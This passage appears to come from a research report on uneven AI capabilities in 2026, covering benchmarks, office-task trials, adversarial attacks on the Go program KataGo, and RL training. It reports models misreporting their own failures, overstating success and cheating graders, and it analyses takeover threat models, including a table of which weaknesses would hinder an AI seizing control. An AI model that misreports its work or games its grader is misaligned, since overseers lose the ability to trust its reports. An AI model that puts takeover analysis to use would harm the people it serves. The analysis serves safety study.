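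ARC Prize nevertheless has good reasons for its plain harness. It wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the engineers who built software around it, and it holds that a truly general system shouldn't need such help. Using the same setup also makes models from different companies comparable. High scores achieved with a custom harness may not carry over to new tasks. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness built by hand for one game and scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

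That result counts against harnesses tailored to a particular task, but not against memory settings that work the same way for every task. Chollet has made a similar distinction, according to the technology site Noqta, accepting general settings that any developer can switch on but not software built to beat the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports results under both conditions.

The better harness is more relevant to the question of takeover. An AI system that tried to gain power would be running in whatever software its developers or users had given it, and a capable programmer could improve that software. A low score under a minimal harness can't establish that a system lacks an ability, because someone might restore the ability in an afternoon without retraining the system.

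### How much of this was teaching to the test?

ARC-AGI attracted a great deal of effort. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to the test, and of internal projects at several large companies. In 2026 the competitions drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. With that many people working on one kind of puzzle, scores could easily improve faster than general ability.

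The drop in scores with each new version of the test supports this suspicion. Models that did well on still grids scored close to zero on the games a few months later. If o3's result had reflected a general ability to cope with novelty, its successors should have done better. Stanford HAI raises a wider concern about contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data and inflate scores.

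Some of the evidence points the other way. ARC Prize bases its final scores on games and puzzles that competitors never see, so they can practise the format but can't memorise the answers. Scores also recovered faster with each new version. More than five years passed between the publication of ARC-AGI-1 and o3's result. ARC-AGI-2 lasted a little over 20 months before a competition entry passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about five months before Astra's 99.9%. If each version had required new tricks, there would be no obvious reason for the intervals to shrink so much, although bigger budgets and more competitors probably explain some of the change.

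Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, is a more informative test because it has no prize attached. The player assembles a deck of cards over a long series of fights, and a poor early choice can lose the game an hour later. Epoch AI had models play it by clicking on the screen, without human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

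At the highest difficulty, Astra won only 17% of games and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win about 85%. The game is nearly a decade old, and the models' training data includes a lot about it, so Epoch also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the sequel's highest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35% of games, compared with about 95% for top players. Prior knowledge therefore can't fully explain the models' success.

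Slay the Spire isn't a perfectly neutral test, since OpenAI had already cited it in July as a game its model could beat, but it has attracted far less effort than ARC-AGI. Models improved quickly at the game but still trail the best humans by a wide margin, while on ARC-AGI-3 there is almost no gap. This is roughly what we would expect if the improvement on ARC-AGI was partly general and partly specific to the test.

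### Crashing waves and rising tides

Puzzles and card games are still very different from ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) studied ordinary work more directly and asked whether abilities arrive suddenly or gradually. They call it a "crashing wave" when models quickly go from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and a "rising tide" when success improves slowly across many tasks at once.

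The researchers took 6,648 tasks that a language model could plausibly help with from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and turned them into 12,078 assignments. They gave each assignment to five models from a pool of 41. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, producing more than 60,000 ratings. A 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits.

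Mertens and colleagues then estimated how success depends on T, the time a person would need for the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀T))).

The number a sets the general level of success, and b is the slope, which measures how much harder longer tasks are. If the slope is steep, models at any given time handle short tasks well and long ones badly, with a fairly narrow band in between. As models improve, this band moves towards longer tasks, and the tasks it reaches go from failure to success in quick succession. If the slope is shallow, there is no such band.

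The slope was −0.27, so a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length should succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had found a much steeper decline on programming and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues put that slope at −1.08, which would lower the same model's success rate from 60% to 34%. They checked several explanations for the difference, including errors in the workers' time estimates, and think the most likely is that the tasks themselves differ. Programming tasks tend to have one correct result, whereas a memo can be acceptable in many ways.

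Progress was steady and fairly quick. The best models of mid-2024 produced acceptable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models did so on more than 70%. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones. Larger models outperformed smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks, which is another sign that scale alone doesn't improve performance equally on all tasks.

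Average success also varied little between types of work, from 50% in law to 69% in installation and repair (counting only the parts of those jobs that a text model could do). But the study's design leaves out many potential weak spots. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen out tasks for which a language model would save less than 10% of the time, and they put all the necessary information in the prompt. The models didn't have to open files, operate software, or go back and forth with other people. So the finding applies only to self-contained written work, and a takeover would involve a lot of other work.

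A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If AI went overnight from always failing to always succeeding at each of a thousand tasks, on dates spread evenly over ten years, its average success rate would rise by a steady ten percentage points a year. The shallow slope rules out sudden gains that arrive in order of task length. It doesn't rule out many small jumps in no particular order, and jagged systems might well develop that way. The average is what matters to an employer with thousands of tasks, but a plan that relies on one difficult step depends on when AI becomes able to do that step.

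Comparing the MIT figures with ARC-AGI-1 scores suggests that a gap closes much faster when people target it. The best ARC-AGI-1 score by an OpenAI model went from 5% to 75.7% in the seven months after GPT-4o's release, which raised the odds of success (successes per failure) about sixtyfold. The odds on the MIT tasks rose by a factor of 1.6 over roughly twice as long. The comparison is crude, because the ARC-AGI-1 result comes from a costly record-setting run on a single test, while the MIT figure is an average over thousands of tasks with human judges, but the difference is too large for those details to explain all of it.

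A weak spot with a leaderboard, a prize and an easy way to check answers is therefore unlikely to protect anyone for long. One that nobody measures could last years longer, though perhaps not many. Mertens and colleagues calculate that if the trend up to 2025 continued, the best models would do acceptable work on 88% to 97% of attempts at most of the tasks they studied by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario, since growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models in their data are from the third quarter of 2025, before any of the models that beat ARC-AGI-3.

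## Which weak spots remained at the end of 2026?

By the autumn of 2026, people had to search deliberately to find leading models failing at simple tasks. Researchers who searched found simple errors mainly in tasks involving pictures. They found subtler faults in longer pieces of work, some of which were hard to distinguish from differences of opinion.

### Easy questions about pictures

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency. They gave each original question three close variants, so the 544 questions form 136 families of four. In one family, the model must list the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. A model that gets one version right by luck will probably get another wrong.

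Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and charted twelve of them, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All twelve got at least 98.5% of the families right when one success in four attempts was enough, so even the weaker models could usually find the answer. Consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the top score to GPT-6.2 Astra.

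Random errors alone would account for much of the drop between single and consistent success. A model that is right 97% of the time gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time if its errors are random. The five best models averaged 85.8%, which is not much worse.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. The likely reason is that the model misses details when it first takes in the picture, and later reasoning cannot recover them.

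Google's exam was made of questions that some model had already failed, so it was bound to turn up failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this problem by checking that ordinary people can solve each question, regardless of how models do on it. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of perception, from reading text in images to visual tracking, and can't be answered from general knowledge alone. Models still showed consistent weaknesses, so their trouble with pictures isn't just due to how Google chose its questions.

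Some of these errors recur across repeated attempts and different models. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of what people notice in a scene without trying. One question is whether the chains in a photograph of horses pulling ploughs are bearing the load. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that they hang slack. The same models also answered three times each that two more books wouldn't fit on a library shelf, though the photograph shows gaps in it. Elorian, an AI company, chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. But all nine attempts at each question produced the same wrong answer, so switching between these companies' models would not have helped.

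There is evidence that this gap is closing too. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a test from June, the gap in perceptual reliability narrowed as models became more capable. Google DeepMind has also offered $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If ARC-AGI is any guide, this attention will lead models to overcome those weaknesses sooner.

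### Eleven tasks from a real office

To see how models cope with actual work, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and study design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

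The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that a 65% score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria first. It adds that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

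The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of samples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

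*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a follow-up with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index.

These results make the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that a model masters, the test will keep showing failures however good the models get.

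A strict pass mark similarly conceals how close failures were. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether an agent doing tax work can search a client's records and spot problems that the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. A pass required 95% of the marks, which may be the right standard for a tax return, but a model that earned 90% every time would have scored zero.

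### From blunders to poor judgement

The failures of 2025 were much cruder. Toner describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop at Anthropic's office. It hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes made up the address where customers should send payment, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. In another experiment, Gemini tried to sell merchandise online and reported bugs in the web store, but nearly all of them were its own failures to click in the right place.

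About a year later, Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and co-wrote the 2023 study that named the jagged frontier. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the same work from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business, but suspected it would have needed a few hours of human help a week.

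Mollick concludes that the unevenness in AI's abilities no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe. His best example is a website about a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched and built the site, and had other agents criticise the text and check the facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It did not identify any of these problems itself, though it could fix each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

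Mollick isn't sure whether this is a weakness of the AI, a difference in taste, or his own failure to explain what he wanted. The Epoch experiment is less ambiguous, since a budget that prevents models from answering is clearly a mistake. That mistake is also a more sophisticated version of what Gemini did in 2025, when it blamed the web store for its own misclicks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports something similar from agents that tried to invent a new training method. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method invented by humans, but the agents overstated their success.

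As models have improved, they have been held to a higher standard. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to choose better questions, a test most political scientists would also fail. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses according to which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. In 2026, weak judgement often meant judgement worse than that of the best people in a field, which is a much smaller gap than being unable to run a shop.

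### Learning from practice

Many AI researchers considered the lack of continual learning the most important remaining gap. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's training has ended, similar to how a new employee who gets comments on a cluttered chart does better the next week. In July 2026 there was good evidence that models lacked this ability.

Epoch AI's test of it, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game about exploring a wilderness. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it is almost entirely about cards, so poor spatial reasoning shouldn't matter much. A model takes notes as it plays. It has eight playthroughs to learn, and the next two count towards its score.

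Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found in July that models did not improve even over 30 playthroughs. In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch banned the card, which was reasonable because a high score from one trick isn't evidence of gradual learning. Still, finding a loophole that the game's designers had missed doesn't suggest weakness, and people guarding against a takeover would worry about that ability.

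Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over just ten playthroughs, and that they gain nearly as much from practice as people do. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so this gap went from wide to almost closed in about five months.

The models learn by writing notes and reading them later, while their parameters stay the same. Notes work well for rules and strategies that can be put into words, but ten playthroughs of one board game are too little evidence to tell whether notes can replace years of practice in a laboratory or a negotiation.

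### Toner's four reasons, a year on

Toner gave four reasons in October 2025 to expect AI to stay uneven. The 2026 results support some of them better than others.

The first reason is that some results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to get for a mathematical proof but hard to get for a business strategy that takes years to play out. Toner's everyday example is planning summer camps for several children with different friends and schedules. Epoch's results fit this reason well, since the models were better at coding than at designing experiments. But the errors with pictures don't fit it, because the colour of a letter is easy to check. A particular model can also be weak in a field where results are easy to check. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, and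 the overall winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, was bad at software engineering, where code is routinely tested by other programs. Checkable results make training possible, but a developer still has to train the model well on those tasks.

Toner's second reason is that some context can't be pasted into a prompt. A colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University has to know which of several clumsy portals to use, which guidance is out of date, and whom to call for an exception. Epoch gave its models the written part of such knowledge, but they still missed the unwritten part, such as what makes a chart look like an Epoch chart. This reason has weakened more than the others. Fable 5.2 collected its own context from 201 local governments, and a model that learns from practice can pick up some of the rest on the job, though it would still depend on people at Georgetown responding to it.

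The third reason is that banks and armies, unlike scientists, have adversaries who try to confuse the AI they use. Toner described prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, as an obstacle to using agents widely. Humanity's First Exam, Epoch's office tasks and EBR-bench don't include an attacker, so good scores on them are not evidence that a model can withstand one.

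AI's hacking ability advanced quickly in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, apparently because AI was finding them at scale. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April. But an AI that is very good at hacking could still be easy to trick, because it can test whether a break-in works but can't easily test itself against a trick that nobody has tried yet.

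The last reason is the physical world. Toner notes that robots already do some materials research, where a machine can mix a powder or a liquid and measure its properties. They are much further from doing the work of the chemistry lab where her husband works, which involves building a part, finding out why it doesn't quite fit, and building another. Even someone advising such a lab remotely draws on decades of experience handling equipment.

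The picture tests are relevant to robotics because a robot that stocks shelves has to judge whether two more books will fit, which the models in Elorian's example got wrong. In a factory, engineers can fix the position of every object in advance and let the robot practise the same movement thousands of times, so poor intuition about scenes matters less there than in a stranger's house or a damaged power station. Mollick's definition of general intelligence leaves out physical work and dealing with people, so Fable 5.2 could come close to meeting it without making progress on Toner's last reason.

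### Which gaps would matter in a takeover

An AI system that couldn't read a clock on a wall would not be much worse at taking over, because any computer can supply the time as text. Other weaknesses are harder to work around:

| Remaining weak spot | Would it hinder a takeover? |
|---|---|
| Counting objects and reading colours in pictures | Hardly, where software supplies the same information as text |
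| Taste in design and literature | Little, except where persuasion depends on it |
| Understanding scenes and handling objects | Only if no people or specialised machines would do the physical work |
| Choosing what to try and interpreting the results | Probably, since plans against intelligent opposition depend on it |
| Noticing its own mistakes | Probably, since few steps come with an automatic check |
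| Learning from experience | Probably, since the situation would be new |
| Resisting deliberate deception | Probably, since defenders could set traps |

Noticing mistakes matters especially in long plans. In the earlier example of a twenty-step plan, catching nine in ten mistakes raised the odds of success from 36% to 90%, while catching only half would raise them to about 60%. GPT-6 Astra's budget error is the worst kind for a long plan, because the model saw the failed runs but misread them. Fable's fact-checking agents caught the problems they were assigned to find, but none was assigned to check for dullness.

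Learning is a less certain obstacle. EBR-bench allows eight practice runs before the score counts, while people who detected a takeover attempt might not allow another. But an AI system could practise many parts of a takeover separately during ordinary work, where hacking, negotiating and managing other agents are all legitimate jobs. Copies of the system could also share notes, so that each would start with the others' experience.

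## Do systems already far above human level still have holes?

The AI models of 2026 are still worse than the best people at many things, so their weak spots may disappear as they get stronger. Board games offer a test of this because they have the longest record of machines far above human level. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, and Go programs have beaten top professionals since 2016. If superhuman strength were enough to remove weak spots, these programs should have none left.

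### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the promising ones. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

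Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its first successful attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on the official count. After Wang and colleagues restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

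The researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new attacker builds a small group that looks dead, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then gradually surrounds the ring. A human player would notice the danger and save the ring with a simple move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

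The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost, chosen from points where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

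The attacker plays Go badly. On a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo, so it makes poor opening moves and sets a trap that ordinary players don't fall into.

But people can copy the trap, because it is a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves, and a good player can adapt it to whatever the program does. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

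Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo in 2026. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin received two extra stones and more time to make the chances roughly equal. He won two of the three games. So the best human needs a head start against KataGo in ordinary play, while a weaker player who knows about rings can give KataGo a head start and still win.

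### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average strength is how well it does across the games it normally plays, while its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best equipped to beat it. Self-play mostly improves the average, because the program practises the positions that tend to come up when it plays copies of itself. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Wang and colleagues that rings are normally very rare.

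If a ring decides one ordinary game in a thousand, and the program always loses those games instead of winning half of them, its win rate against an equal opponent falls from 50% to 49.95%. That is a drop of about a third of a point on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. Hardly any tournament would reveal the difference. But an opponent that can create a ring in every game will win nearly every game.

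This is probably why the weakness stayed hidden. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts have used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before they did. Finding it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The rings themselves cause the network to misjudge positions. Wang and colleagues constructed pairs of positions in which changing a few stones completed or broke a ring without changing the score, the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo judged the two positions in each pair very differently.

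### Three attempts at a repair

A weakness that novices can learn to avoid should be easy to fix in a superhuman program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had been starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when researchers trained it further against the repaired network, it found other kinds of ring that worked. They also discovered a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions.

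In another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds but not the newest one.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the program might misjudge large rings because it used a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can relate distant points directly. This program also lost to ring attacks, although it was weaker than KataGo and reached top human level only with a lot of search.

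The win rates below are for newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 or more visits. The result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from the research group's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | A different ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
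| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| Same practice, with the newer attacks added (May 2024) | A larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many exposed stones | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Ring on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 visits |

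The defences made attacks harder to find, and some attacks failed once KataGo searched more deeply. Protecting KataGo against any particular attack also took little effort. But what it learned about one ring carried over poorly to the next, even though people find the variants about equally easy to handle.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many errors that fixing one would always leave others to exploit. The results so far fall somewhere in between. Most of the reliable attacks use rings, but rings come in so many forms that nine rounds of training didn't cover them, though more rounds might. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, so a way to find attacks with less computing power would let developers train against many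 more.

Later work has been encouraging but inconclusive. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two kinds of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games. But the attacker in a recorded game can't adapt to a new defence, and KataGo's own training had also worked well against an attacker that stayed the same. KataGo switched to transformers in the summer of 2026, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That may well help with rings, but as of December 2026 no published defence appears to have held up against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

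### Fortresses in chess

Chess players have long known about positions that computers misjudge. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the opponent can't break through, however many extra pieces the opponent has. A person can see that nothing will get past a wall of pawns, but a chess engine may examine millions of continuations, find a large material advantage at the end of each, and evaluate the position as winning. The physicist Roger Penrose devised two well-known fortress positions, and argued that human creativity isn't entirely algorithmic.

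In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions, including fortresses and variations on Penrose's two. They tested whether AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, could tell wins, draws and losses apart. A quickly trained version got only 3.64% right. When the researchers let it start practice games from the same positions, without giving it the answers, it got 96.23%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because ordinary AlphaZero scores 41% to 45% on this set elsewhere in the study. Still, a computer can clearly learn to judge most of these positions correctly.

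AlphaZero's learning depended heavily on which positions it had practised. After training on a random two-thirds of the set, it solved 88% of the rest, which were mostly variations on positions it had seen. But when the researchers held back one of Penrose's positions and all its variations from training, it solved only 12% of them. KataGo had similar trouble with new rings.

Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of ten AlphaZero players and rewarded most of them for playing differently from one another. Choosing the best player for each opening made the team 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. The team scored 50% on the 53 positions, compared with 45% for AlphaZero alone. On 55% of the positions, at least one player was right, and all ten were wrong on the rest.

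General progress in chess engines has helped more. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading engine, solved 32% of the positions, and Stockfish 15 solved 57%. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, solved 58%. With only two minutes per move, Crystal solved 54% and Stockfish 15 solved 42%, so the special code did help when time was short.

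Transformers seem to have brought further gains. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a fortress in which the model finds the only drawing move and correctly judges the position a draw, which the leading search-based engines fail to do. This is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how many fortresses the model handles correctly. The evidence on playing strength is firmer. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a transformer network made the engine Leela Chess Zero over 100 Elo points stronger, and that Leela, using such networks, beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

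Different engines also have different weak spots. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a famous problem, Plaskett's Puzzle, that Stockfish solved by examining nearly 1.9 billion positions, while Leela searched the wrong moves.

Weak spots in chess have become rarer as engines have improved. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position and getting it to overreach, but Zahavy and colleagues note that such successes have become less common. KataGo's weakness with rings of stones has not diminished in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so KataGo may not be typical of superhuman systems.

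### Would a general AI make the same mistakes?

KataGo differs greatly from a general-purpose model. A person can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few sentences, but KataGo learns only from practice games. A general model could read about the attack and write a short program to check whether any of its groups was in danger. KataGo also keeps no memory between games, which is why it could lose to the same attack 973 times in 1,000 games. A general model that takes notes, as the newest ones do when they play Earthborne Rangers, might start guarding against the attack after two or three losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning.

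Letting a system think longer is a less dependable remedy. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's search is already a kind of self-reflection, since it looks at what would follow from a move and revises its choice. They examined the last winnable position in each of ten games KataGo lost. It had chosen wrongly with 1,600 search visits per move, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. However, the same network evaluates the positions in the search, so its blind spot affects the search too. Attackers trained against deeper search also learned to set traps that took longer to close, averaging 8.4 moves instead of 6.4.

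A general model that reviews its own plan could have the same problem, because it may check the plan with the same faulty judgement it used to make it. Asking another model won't always help, since different models can make the same mistake, as they did on Elorian's picture questions. A check works best when it doesn't share the model's flaw, as with Lean or the hand-written rule about passing.

In other respects, a Go program is easier to make robust than a general agent. An attacker can only make legal moves, the program is far stronger than any human, and the developers knew exactly which weakness they wanted to fix. A general agent has to deal with text, images and all kinds of people, so it could go wrong in many more ways. The Go results make it likely that general systems will still have some severe weaknesses when they first surpass people. They are much weaker evidence of how long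 those weaknesses would last, because a general system could understand a description of its own flaw. But someone would have to find the flaw first, and with KataGo that took about three years and an opponent trained to find flaws.

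## Can reinforcement learning on agent tasks fill the gaps?

KataGo's developer tried to remove its weakness by adding ring positions to its practice games. AI companies do something similar with language models. They find work a model does badly, build a simulated workplace where it can practise, and score its attempts automatically. Developers have to find and close gaps one by one if the model gets better only at the work it practised, but if it gets better at other work too, practice may also close gaps nobody has noticed. This matters for takeover because no company builds practice tasks for taking control from humanity, so an AI system could become good at it only by combining or extending skills it had learned for other purposes.

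### How a model learns from an agent task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these simulated workplaces, which the industry calls RL environments. In one of their examples, the task is to fix a bug in a computer program. The environment is a copy of the program's files from before anyone fixed the bug, with tools for reading, editing and running them. The model gets an instruction and may take hundreds of steps before it ends its attempt. A grader, in this case a set of tests that fail until the bug is gone, then scores the attempt. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely.

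The algorithm usually compares several attempts at the same task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used eight attempts per task when they trained an open coding model. An attempt with score R gets an "advantage" of

A = (R − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

If two of the eight attempts fix the bug and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely and every step of the failed ones less likely. The algorithm doesn't identify which steps made the difference, but useful steps appear more often in successes, so over many attempts they become more likely.

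If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves with probability q, the chance of this is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% if the model solves the task one time in ten and 92% if it solves it one time in a hundred. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time.

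RL is good at making a model reliable at things it can sometimes do. That suits weaknesses like those in Humanity's First Exam, where the best models always found the answer within four tries. RL is much worse at teaching a model something it never gets right, so developers then have to supply easier versions, worked examples or partial marks. For example, Mehta and colleagues gave 0.25 to an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements, but zero to any attempt that broke something that used to work.

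### Why checkable work improves first

RL needs a very large number of scored attempts. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a post by Mechanize, which sells RL environments, assumes 64 attempts per task, at a computing cost of $480 for each training run. If an expert needed half an hour to mark each attempt, marking one task would take 32 hours. Software tests can often do the same marking in minutes, so developers started with mathematics and code.

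Even in code, RL improves only what the grader measures. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* points out that environments often don't check whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether the model has made a decision that will be hard to reverse. Models also find ways to cheat. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentions models that look up the solution, or find a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed.

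RL can therefore widen the gaps between a model's skills before it narrows them. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of coding tasks and 40% of negotiations. Training on code raises the coding score to 90%, and 30% of the gain carries over, so the negotiation score rises to 55%. The two scores were equal and are now 35 points apart. The gap stays wide unless developers later find a way to train negotiation. If they do, and the negotiation score reaches 80%, the gap can be at most 20 points, because the coding score can't exceed 100%.

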